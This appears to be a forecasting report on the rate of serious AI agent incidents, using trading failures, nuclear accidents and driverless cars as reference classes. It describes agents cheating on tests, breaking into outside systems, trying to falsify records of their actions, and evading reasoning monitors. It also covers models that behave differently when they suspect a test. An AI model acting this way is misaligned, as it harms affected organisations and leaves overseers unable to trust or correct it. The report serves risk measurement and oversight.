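**A reasonable estimate is 0.1 failures per year that cost at least $100 million each, with a range of 0.05 to 0.3.** The central figure comes from the two clear cases in 21 years. Counting the Flash Crash and Citigroup's fines would double it. The top of the range is the rate from 2006 to 2012, which may be a better guide to AI agents if later safeguards reduced the risk and agents don't yet have equivalents. Undisclosed losses at private firms could also make the true rate higher. The count leaves out losses from programs that worked as intended, such as the losses at many quantitative hedge funds in August 2007, when funds with similar holdings sold at the same time.

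**The first such loss came about six years after wide adoption**, counting from around 2006, when US exchanges were moving most share trading onto electronic systems. The delay would be four years if the Flash Crash counts, and about 15 if wide adoption began with the electronic markets of the late 1990s.

The dangerous period for a particular system can come much sooner. Knight's new code failed on the first day it handled the orders it was written for. *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reports that Everbright had used its system for fewer than 15 trading days and that the system was outside the firm's risk controls. Lobstar Wilde made its mistake within three days of going live. A forecaster should therefore consider how often companies release new agents or change existing ones, as well as how long agents have been in use.

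Similar trading programs tend to react to each other, and this carries over well to AI agents, which may share the same underlying model. At Hugging Face, agents also influenced each other directly through messages. Speed carries over too, because an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone works out what is wrong, and a hurried fix can make matters worse.

Exchanges can halt trading or cancel trades, but there is mostly no equivalent safeguard for AI agents. An AI company can shut down agents running on its own servers, but nobody can undo the theft of a file or cancel a cryptocurrency payment. This difference makes the rate of trading failures too low an estimate for agents. But trading programs can commit billions of dollars within minutes, while most agents control nothing comparable, which makes the estimate too high. This second difference will shrink as companies give agents more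 access to money and important systems.

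## Industrial accidents and driverless cars as reference classes

The worm and trading records give rates per year, but not per unit of activity, because nobody measured the activity behind them. We do have that measure for nuclear power, in reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and for driverless cars, in miles. Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the chance of a serious accident before one had happened, so we can check their estimates against the record.

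### Event trees and fault trees

An accident that has never happened usually requires several failures at once, and many of those have happened separately. Engineers estimate how often each failure occurs and combine the estimates. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

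Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents in security tests try to reach an outside computer 50 times a year. A main filter and a backup each miss 10% of attempts. If the filters fail independently, both miss 1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1). Staff then stop the agent unless the monitoring tool misses it (10% of the time) or they ignore the alert (20%), so they fail 28% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.8).

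| Filters | Staff response | Outcome | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work (99%) | Not needed | Blocked attempt | 49.5 |
| Fail (1%) | Works (72%) | Near miss | 0.36 |
| Fail (1%) | Fails (28%) | Break-in | 0.14 |

This gives an estimate of one break-in about every seven years, even if none has ever happened. But the estimate depends heavily on the filters being independent. If there is also a 2% chance that a single configuration mistake has disabled both, they fail together about 3% of the time, and the estimate rises to one break-in every two and a half years.

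Fukushima is a real example of this problem. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the nuclear complex's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, calculates that if each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

*Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out a related assumption, that events that start accidents are independent of the state of the safety systems. This assumption is doubtful for AI agents, which may look for weak safeguards and try harder when they find one.

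A tree also leaves out any accident its authors didn't think of. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) acknowledges that listing thousands of accident sequences does not make the list complete. For example, engineers developed detailed fire models only after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks.

### The 1975 estimate and the record

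Early estimates of reactor accident risk relied on expert opinion. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 poll that put the chance of a severe accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. The government admitted at the time that nobody knew the true figure.

NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used event and fault trees instead, and took 60 people three years. It estimated one core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, per 20,000 reactor-years. US commercial reactors of the type it covered had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the statistical "rule of three", that record showed only that the rate was probably below one per 67 reactor-years, so the estimate depended almost entirely on the trees. After a critical review in 1978, NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

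In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, US reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years, and at the study's rate the chance of a melt that early was 2%. But stopping the count right after an accident exaggerates the rate. By the end of 2011, US reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years and still had only one melt. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 17%, so the US record alone doesn't refute the estimate.

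The worldwide record is a stronger test, although researchers disagree about which accidents to include. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) counts four core melts at power reactors: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland. Raju leaves out Dumfries but includes two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. The last row of the table extends Rose and Sweeting's count to the end of 2026, assuming no further melts and about 415 operating reactors, the current number according to the German safety organisation GRS.

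| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 |
| Rose and Sweeting, Fukushima as one | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Rose and Sweeting, extended to 2026 | 4 | About 21,000 | 1 in 5,250 |

The extended rate is about four times the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000, which falls just outside the extended rate's 95% confidence interval of 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 19,000. The 1975 study was probably too optimistic, but it was much closer than a one-in-a-million guess. It covered only US water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design.

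Estimates of the largest losses were much less accurate. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) compared curves from 1970s safety studies with a database of 99 nuclear incidents. The curves underestimated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that tree-based analysis underestimated accident risk in nearly all such comparisons.

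Shared causes and missing scenarios probably explain more of the problem than the rates of individual failures do. According to the NRC, early expert guesses about how often accident-starting events occur turned out to be too high.

Manufacturers estimate far lower rates for newer reactors, such as about one core-damage accident in two million reactor-years for Westinghouse's AP1000. We can't test that figure directly against the record of older reactors. Raju argues that even rapid improvements in safety could not reconcile such low rates with the number of past accidents. This is a good reason to distrust the method behind these estimates, but we can't infer the AP1000's true rate from it.

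### Fukushima as one accident or three

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Raju counts three accidents because each reactor contributed its own operating years to the total. Rose and Sweeting count one because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Counting three would raise their rate from 1 in 3,700 reactor-years to about 1 in 2,500.

A forecaster should count three meltdowns when estimating how many reactors will melt down, but only one accident when estimating whether any accident will happen by a certain date, because three meltdowns in the same week don't make an accident in other years more likely. With 415 reactors and the extended record, counting one gives a 55% chance of at least one accident in ten years. Counting three gives 69%, which is too high, and makes the confidence interval too narrow, because the usual formula assumes independent events. For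 the same reason, the July 2026 break-in counts as one incident, however many agents took part.

The severity threshold matters even more. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) estimates a 14% chance of a level 7 accident, the highest level on the international scale of nuclear events, somewhere in the world in a random five-year period. It estimates a 67% chance of an accident at level 4 or above. Assuming a constant rate, these convert to about 3% and 20% a year.

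### Accident precursors

The 1978 review also recommended studying smaller failures that could have led to a core melt. After Three Mile Island, NRC set up a programme to do this, described in its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). Plants must report certain failures. Analysts enter what went wrong into a model of the plant and calculate the chance that it would have led to core damage. An event is generally a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

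Few reports pass these thresholds. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 reports from plants, and the first screening removed 141 of them. NRC identified ten precursors that year, including one for which no plant had filed such a report.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists 57 significant precursors to core damage between 1969 and 2002, and none since. The worst was the Browns Ferry fire, which had a 40% chance of damaging the core. A 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California had a 30% chance. The list excludes Three Mile Island because that accident did damage the core.

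The 57 probabilities add up to about 1.1, so near misses this serious should have produced about one core melt on average, which matches the actual US total. Dividing that sum by the 3,731 reactor-years up to 2011 gives a rate of one melt per 3,500 reactor-years, without using any actual melts. This is encouraging for forecasters who have near misses but no serious accidents to count.

However, the close match is partly luck. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco make up two-thirds of the total, so a different estimate for either would change the total considerably. The NRC also calculated the probabilities after Three Mile Island had shown what could go wrong, and it says its simpler early calculations may have overestimated some of them. The method needs thorough reporting and a good model of the system, and records of near misses among AI agents are much sparser.

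A near miss helps prevent accidents only if the right people learn about it. In September 1977, a pressure relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the chance of core damage at one in 1,000. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there had not heard about the earlier case. They misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling.

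### Is there a fixed ratio of near misses to accidents?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major workplace injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If such a ratio held everywhere, a forecaster could estimate the number of serious incidents by counting near misses and dividing by the ratio.

The invented tree has 0.36 near misses and 0.14 break-ins a year, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. Better filters would reduce both without changing the ratio. Halving the rate at which staff fail to respond would turn some break-ins into near misses, raising the ratio to about 6 to 1. The ratio therefore stays fixed only if the last safeguard works equally well over time.

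Sornette and colleagues found some evidence that the ratio of large to small losses is stable. The rate of nuclear incidents fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, but this ratio did not change detectably. They concluded that the industry had become better at preventing incidents but not at stopping them from growing. In their data, losses ten times as large were about a fifth as common. The same pattern would appear if each stage of an accident multiplied the damage by ten and had a 20% chance of leading to the next.

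Other evidence counts against using a simple ratio. Two of the 74 US precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total estimated risk, so counting all 74 equally would be misleading. Minor accidents can also have different causes from major ones. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, managers were on board to celebrate seven years without a serious injury. The rig's good record on slips and falls was weak evidence about its risk of a blowout.

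Differences in reporting can also change the ratio. Rose and Sweeting found that the recorded rate of nuclear incidents in the United States was more than three times the rate elsewhere, but they could not tell whether US reactors had more incidents or people there recorded them more thoroughly. A forecaster should therefore use only near misses that share a cause with the accident in question, and weight each one by how close it came to being an accident.

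### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will inevitably have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, which means one failure leads to another before people can work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. He also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

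Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at UC Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to avoid such accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found these organisations trained constantly, had people check each other's work, encouraged staff to report mistakes, and let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. Their work suggests good management can keep even complex, tightly coupled systems safe for long periods.

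The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so they couldn't show that others with the same habits had avoided accidents. Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents should happen, so a long safe period is hard to count against it. Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using near misses with US nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. But the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Three Mile Island was a poor example of an unforeseeable accident, because the failure at Davis-Besse had given warning.

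The list of significant precursors suggests that differences between plants matter. Davis-Besse had seven of the 57, although the United States had about 100 reactors for much of the period. That is far too many to be chance, but the plant's design may have contributed, not just its management.

The July 2026 break-in gives some support to both views. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found an unplanned way to interact, and OpenAI had warnings that a high-reliability organisation might have handled better. A forecaster can take Perrow's theory as a reason to expect failures that no one has listed, and can adjust the estimate for a particular organisation according to how it responds to warnings.

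### Driverless cars

Driverless cars resemble AI agents more than reactors do, because companies update the cars' software often and many cars run the same version. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The car's safety driver was looking at a phone.

Uber's driverless cars had driven roughly three million miles when one of them killed someone, while US drivers have about one death per 90 million miles. That makes Uber's cars look 30 times as dangerous. But with only one death, the 95% confidence interval runs from one death per 500,000 miles to one per 120 million, so the cars could have been as safe as human drivers. The estimate also depends on which cars are in the reference class. Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven about five million miles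 without killing anyone, and including those miles would cut the estimated rate by more than half.

Waymo has now driven many more miles. In November 2026, Fortune reported the company's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles up to June, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This is fairly strong evidence because injury crashes are common enough to compare. Deaths are still too rare, since average US drivers would cause only about three over that distance.

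Even so, a good average can hide problems in particular settings. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that one had tried to pass a police vehicle holding back traffic. The state called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody had been hurt and no car had crashed, but it stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It had already halted freeway rides in California once that year.

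Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A forecaster can learn little about closed freeway lanes from millions of miles on city streets. Likewise, a long record of agents writing code safely is weak evidence about agents that manage payments. Forecasters need to count miles or runs from the setting where the new event could happen.

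### Rates and delays for a forecast

**Power reactors have had about one core melt per 5,000 reactor-years, with a range of 2,000 to 20,000.** With 415 reactors worldwide, that is about 0.08 melts a year, or one every 13 years. The rate of nuclear accidents costing at least $100 million must be higher, because some cost that much without a melt. At Davis-Besse, corrosion found in the reactor's lid in 2002 cost the owner several hundred million dollars in repairs and replacement power. There is no well-established case of a single driverless car crash directly causing a $100 million loss, so driverless cars don't provide a useful rate for losses of that size.

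Forecasters can't convert a rate per reactor-year into a rate per agent run, but they can more easily apply the gap between the 1975 estimate and the accident record. If a company uses a tree to estimate how often its agents will cause a serious incident, a forecaster might multiply the result by about four, with a range of one to ten. This correction rests on one study of one industry, and the error could be much larger for extreme losses.

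The first very costly accident at a nuclear power plant, Three Mile Island in 1979, came about ten years after wide adoption, if wide adoption is dated to around 1970, when many commercial reactors were opening. It came 25 years after the first reactor began supplying a power grid, in 1954.

Problems with driverless cars came sooner. Herzberg died before any company had opened a fully driverless taxi service to the general public. Waymo opened one in 2020. In October 2023, a car run by its rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. If the cost of that response counts, the first $100 million loss came about three years after Waymo's launch, though Cruise was already losing a lot of money.

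Shared causes, missing scenarios and small failures that grow all carry over from reactors to agents, but the stability of the nuclear rate does not. A reactor runs for decades with a licensed design, and its operator must report failures. Companies replace their agents' models every few months, often without a regulator's approval, and many failures never become public. The 1975 study warned against multiplying its rate by the number of reactors expected in 2000, because later designs would differ. It predicted they would be safer, and Rose and Sweeting found that the rate of recorded incidents fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. Newer agents may make fewer mistakes too, but they can do more damage and get around more safeguards, so a forecaster can't assume that their incident rate will fall.

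## Records of AI incidents, near misses and exposure

Nuclear plant operators must report certain failures, and companies that test driverless cars in California must report their collisions and their miles. Most companies that build or use AI agents have no such duty. The EU and California do require reports of some serious AI incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither requires authorities to publish them. Forecasters therefore rely on news stories, volunteers and whatever companies choose to disclose.

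### How cases get into the records

The AI Incident Database groups news reports, many of them submitted by the public, into incidents. It held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The total has grown since then, and the database's *AI agent systems* page lists an espionage campaign dated a month later as incident 1263. That incident has 34 reports, while the average is between four and five. The database also ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions, as Sidhu and colleagues describe, so its growth depends partly on how keen volunteers are.

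The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also relies on news reports. It counts hazards, meaning potential dangers, as well as incidents that caused harm.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) automates most of this work. It searches 674 million news articles from 2022 to 2025 and several Chinese-language collections. A keyword filter finds articles about AI, and a language model keeps those that identify who was involved in an incident, what happened, which AI system it concerned, and when or where. Another model compares similar articles in pairs to group reports of the same event. This is more consistent than relying on volunteers, but it leaves out harm that is hard to tie to a date or place. Trends are also difficult to interpret because the sources cover different years. One Chinese archive covers only 2023, and a purchased collection of nearly three million articles starts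 in October 2023, so the number of recorded incidents could jump that autumn even if the actual number did not.

Journalists rarely hear about near misses, so records based on news contain few of them. METR's list of 44 agent incidents fills part of this gap. METR took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its agents compare with others. METR had also found over 100 successful cheating attempts in its tests but listed only the most interesting ones, so the list can't provide a base rate.

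METR's list of cases is more useful for judging how close agents have come to serious harm. METR graded each case by how far the agent went beyond its task and how much it concealed. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR compiled most of the list before the July 2026 break-in, when agents tried to falsify records of their actions.

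*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers a much larger collection of 3,607 user complaints from GitHub, Hacker News and the forum LessWrong. A language model labelled 237 of them as unauthorised access and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and people who are happy with their agents have little reason to post.

### Why counts are a poor guide to trends

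News coverage favours sudden, dramatic events, especially those reported in English. It also comes in waves, because one disclosure can lead to others. Anthropic started reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. The burst of reported incidents that summer was therefore partly the result of more searching.

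Reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems about eight months earlier, in January. The earliest known break-in of this kind is therefore now dated to January instead of April.

The unit of counting can matter even more. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries summarised many conversations, so the 12 together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The increase was sixfold in entries and at least 5,000-fold in cases, and neither number is a good estimate of how much more often chatbots responded in these ways.

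### Correcting for delay, exposure and attention

Public health agencies have similar problems tracking diseases, because test results arrive late and people get tested more when a disease is in the news. Abraham and colleagues adapted three of the agencies' corrections to AI incidents.

The first step is to estimate how many incidents have happened but not yet been reported. For driverless cars, the fitted curve implies that half of all incidents become public within about 17 days, about 59% within 30 days, and 12% only after more than a year. If the database has four incidents from a given month 30 days later, a simple correction divides 4 by 0.59 to estimate a total of about seven.

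Incident counts should then be divided by exposure. From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of driverless car incidents in the database stayed almost flat, while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues take this to suggest that more driving, not more dangerous cars, explains the incidents. The evidence is weak, though, because a decline that large could easily occur by chance (p = 0.27).

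Finally, they adjust for public attention. For deepfakes, they measured attention by Google searches for the term, and exposure by the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that GitHub users had given to eight deepfake tools. After both adjustments, the main increase in risk came in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. Adjusting for searches can remove part of a real increase, because a wave of fraud also makes people search for deepfakes.

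Abraham and colleagues checked the results for driverless cars against California's mandatory collision reports. The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, or 0.20 after allowing for a delay of up to six months. They also used each record to classify every month into one of several phases, such as "rare" or "rapid expansion". The classifications matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

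Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical models can't determine the level of risk from news-based records alone, and that experts should interpret the data. They showed how an expert could use individual reports to work out when Waymo and Cruise expanded in California. They already knew the history, so this is a weak test.

The poor match is less worrying for very large losses. California's records include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, whereas a $100 million loss is hard to hide, especially for a publicly traded company. A forecaster can therefore trust a news-based count of such losses more than a news-based count of deleted files.

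### What a forecast of database entries can support

*AI Incident Forecasting*, a student project, used the AI Incident Database to predict 6 to 11 times as many reported incidents within five years. That implies growth of 43% to 62% a year, with reported incidents doubling every 1.4 to 1.9 years.

The data can support a forecast of how many incidents people will add to the database if their reporting habits stay the same, which would help someone decide how many editors it needs. The forecast doesn't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous. A sixfold rise in reported incidents by 2030 would mean 40% fewer incidents per use if people use AI ten times as much, but twice as many per use if use only triples. The forecast also covers all kinds of AI, so incidents involving agents could grow much faster or slower than the total.

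### Incidents per run

Companies can avoid some of these problems by searching their own logs, because they know how many runs they searched. Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one per 47,000 runs. With so few incidents, the rate is very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from one in 228,000 to one in 16,000.

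The three incidents involved six runs, because four runs of the same test attacked the same company. Counting runs instead of incidents would double the rate to one in 23,500. But those four runs had the same fictional target, which was given a real company's name, so they are closer to one event than to four.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched far more widely, through about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic first scanned them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

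| What is counted | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents found in July | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| 6 runs involved in them | 141,006 test runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 4 incidents known by September | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| Severely harmful acts by Claude Mythos 5 | Runs of a test that recreated its incident | About 80% |
| The same acts by Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Runs of the same test | About 30% |

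The rates differ enormously because most of the 481 million transcripts offered little opportunity for a break-in. In the recreated test, by contrast, every run put the model in a situation where cheating was the only way to succeed. A forecaster can separate these two factors:

chance of a break-in per run = chance of meeting such a situation × chance of breaking in once there

If the second factor is between 30% and 80%, a rate of one in 47,000 means that agents met such a situation in roughly one in 14,000 to one in 38,000 runs. This is only a rough guide, because the three incidents involved different models and circumstances. A forecaster would have to estimate this frequency separately for another company, which may configure its test networks better or worse than Anthropic's partner did.

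A rate per run also counts all runs equally, regardless of length. The runs in these incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and an agent that works for a day has more chances to go wrong than one that answers an email. If companies give agents longer tasks, the rate per run could rise even if the rate per hour stays the same.

### How often agents cheat in tests

Cheating is much more common than breaking into other organisations, so tests can measure it with fewer runs. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far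 Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats 20% of the time in one and never in the others. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. For a company with many shared files, the rate in that scenario matters more than the average.

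The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found higher cheating rates for older models in its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI ran each model 475 times, so the margin of error is about three percentage points, and the differences between the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

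Measured cheating rates also depend on how thoroughly auditors look for cheating and whether they count all runs or only successful ones. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares several audits of cybersecurity tests. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the Cybench test, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis had 22 models attempt 23 tasks and audited every run. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, it accounted for 37.1% of passes. Telling the models that cheating was forbidden and would mean failure reduced the share of all runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after such warnings.

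Cheating rates are more useful for comparing models on the same test, or for checking whether a safeguard works, than for forecasting serious incidents. The share of cheating that leads to a serious incident can't be assumed to be constant. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of AISI's runs, about 4,000 times the rate of break-ins in Anthropic's July review. A new model could cheat less often than an old one but do more damage when it does.

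### Replaying near misses

Anthropic's investigation also suggests a way to judge how close a near miss came to disaster. Researchers can restart a model many times from some point in its transcript and record how often it does harm. The nuclear precursor programme similarly calculates the chance that a failure would have led to core damage.

In one of the three July incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic replayed the run, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. A forecaster who recorded only the original outcome would have been too optimistic about this model.

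Researchers can also change the evidence in the transcript to see what would have prevented the harm. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

A list of near misses weighted in this way would be much more informative than METR's 44 cases alone. Creating it would require companies to save complete transcripts and keep old models available. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log agent incidents systematically and let independent researchers rerun the models involved.

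### Why test results may not carry over to ordinary use

Ordinary use may be safer than the tests, in which Anthropic's models ran without the safeguards in its public products. Anthropic's new live monitors would reliably have caught the behaviour, and the filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding tool would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Anthropic also considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use because most users don't ask an agent to attack anything.

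There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Real users give agents a far greater variety of tasks than testers do, and leave them connected to systems that no tester thought of. Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that its models would behave this badly. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

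Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's recreated scenario, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might be more careful in the real world. But Mythos 5 also said it was in a simulation during the real incident, despite strong evidence that it wasn't, so such statements don't reliably predict what a model would do.

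Cheating is also easier to detect in tests, where people know what it would look like and can check every run. In ordinary use, they might have to ask the agent, and AISI found that models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. Software can also monitor the agent's reasoning, but when Anthropic tried this on its incidents, it found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Few known incidents in ordinary use can therefore mean that agents behave well or that their misbehavior goes unnoticed.

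The difference between rates in tests and in real work probably varies in size and direction by task. A forecaster could start with the rate from a test that resembles the real work, then allow for a real rate several times higher or lower. A small trial in the real setting, with people checking every run, would be better evidence than another benchmark.

### Extrapolating from small tests to rare behaviour

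A company may test a model with a few thousand prompts before millions of people use it. Even if the model never misbehaves in the test, the company needs to know how likely it is to misbehave at full scale. Jones and colleagues (2025) proposed estimating this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century.

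The method depends on the fact that the same prompt can produce different answers. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of causing the harmful behaviour, which researchers can estimate even if it is tiny. For example, they can calculate how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful sentence. Most prompts are practically harmless, so the risk comes mainly from the few with the highest probabilities. As the number of prompts grows, so does the highest probability among them, and it often follows a regular pattern:

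−ln p(n) = c × n^(−k)

Here *p(n)* is the highest probability among *n* prompts, and *c* and *k* are constants that researchers estimate from the riskiest prompts in the test.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The tenfold increase in prompts shrank the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4 (ignoring the minus sign). The formula is based on the assumption that each further tenfold increase will shrink it by a third again.

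| Number of prompts | Chance of the behaviour for the riskiest prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 | Extrapolated |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Extrapolated |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Extrapolated |

A company that looked only at the test would see a model that almost never misbehaves. But among a million users' prompts, at least one would probably cause the behaviour about 7% of the time. This forecast is fairly sensitive to the measurements. If the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts had a one in 20,000 chance of causing the behaviour instead, the 7% would fall to about 2.6%.

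Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of harmful behaviour at up to 1,000 times the number of prompts tested. At that range, a company that had tested 1,000 prompts could forecast behaviour over a million prompts, but not over a billion.

The method is harder to use for agents because a prompt takes seconds to test, but an agent's task can take hours, and estimating a small probability may require thousands of attempts. The method also assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of those people will use later. Anthropic's incidents happened because a test network was connected to the internet by mistake. If no test includes that mistake, extrapolating from the results can't show what an agent would do when it happens. The method is therefore better suited to estimating how often a known kind of failure will occur than to predicting a new kind.

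### Measuring the growth of agent use

Nobody appears to publish a count of how many tasks agents carry out across the industry. Mengesha and colleagues found that data on use are missing or private for most kinds of AI harm. They recommend combining partial sources where possible and otherwise asking experts for a range. If the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, they recommend giving no estimate.

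Substitutes for data on use can be misleading. The number of people with access to an agent is a poor measure of how much they use it. Even if use stays the same, a company's revenue can rise because it charges more, and computing capacity can grow because each task needs more of it. GitHub stars, which Abraham and colleagues used for deepfakes, measure interest in a tool better than they measure use.

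An error in the exposure estimate can reverse the conclusion. Suppose reported incidents grow sixfold and the best estimate is that agent use grows tenfold, but each of the two estimates of use behind that figure could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, use could have grown by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 47. The rate of incidents per use might then have nearly tripled or fallen by almost 90%.

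An error matters less for estimating growth if it is the same in both years. A survey that always misses half of all agent runs will still estimate growth correctly. A forecaster should therefore prefer a crude measure whose method stays the same from year to year over a better one whose method keeps changing.

A company that forecasts incidents among its own agents can avoid most of this uncertainty, because it can count its runs and the hours they take. It should also record which systems each agent could reach, since a million runs without internet access provide almost no evidence about what agents would do with it.

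## Turning a count, including zero, into a probability by a date

Most forecasts give the probability of an event by a certain date, whereas the reference classes give rates, such as 0.2 large worm outbreaks a year. If the rate is known and constant at λ events a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−λt), so 0.2 a year gives 18% within one year and 63% within five. For a first-of-its-kind incident, however, nobody knows the rate, and the count so far is zero.

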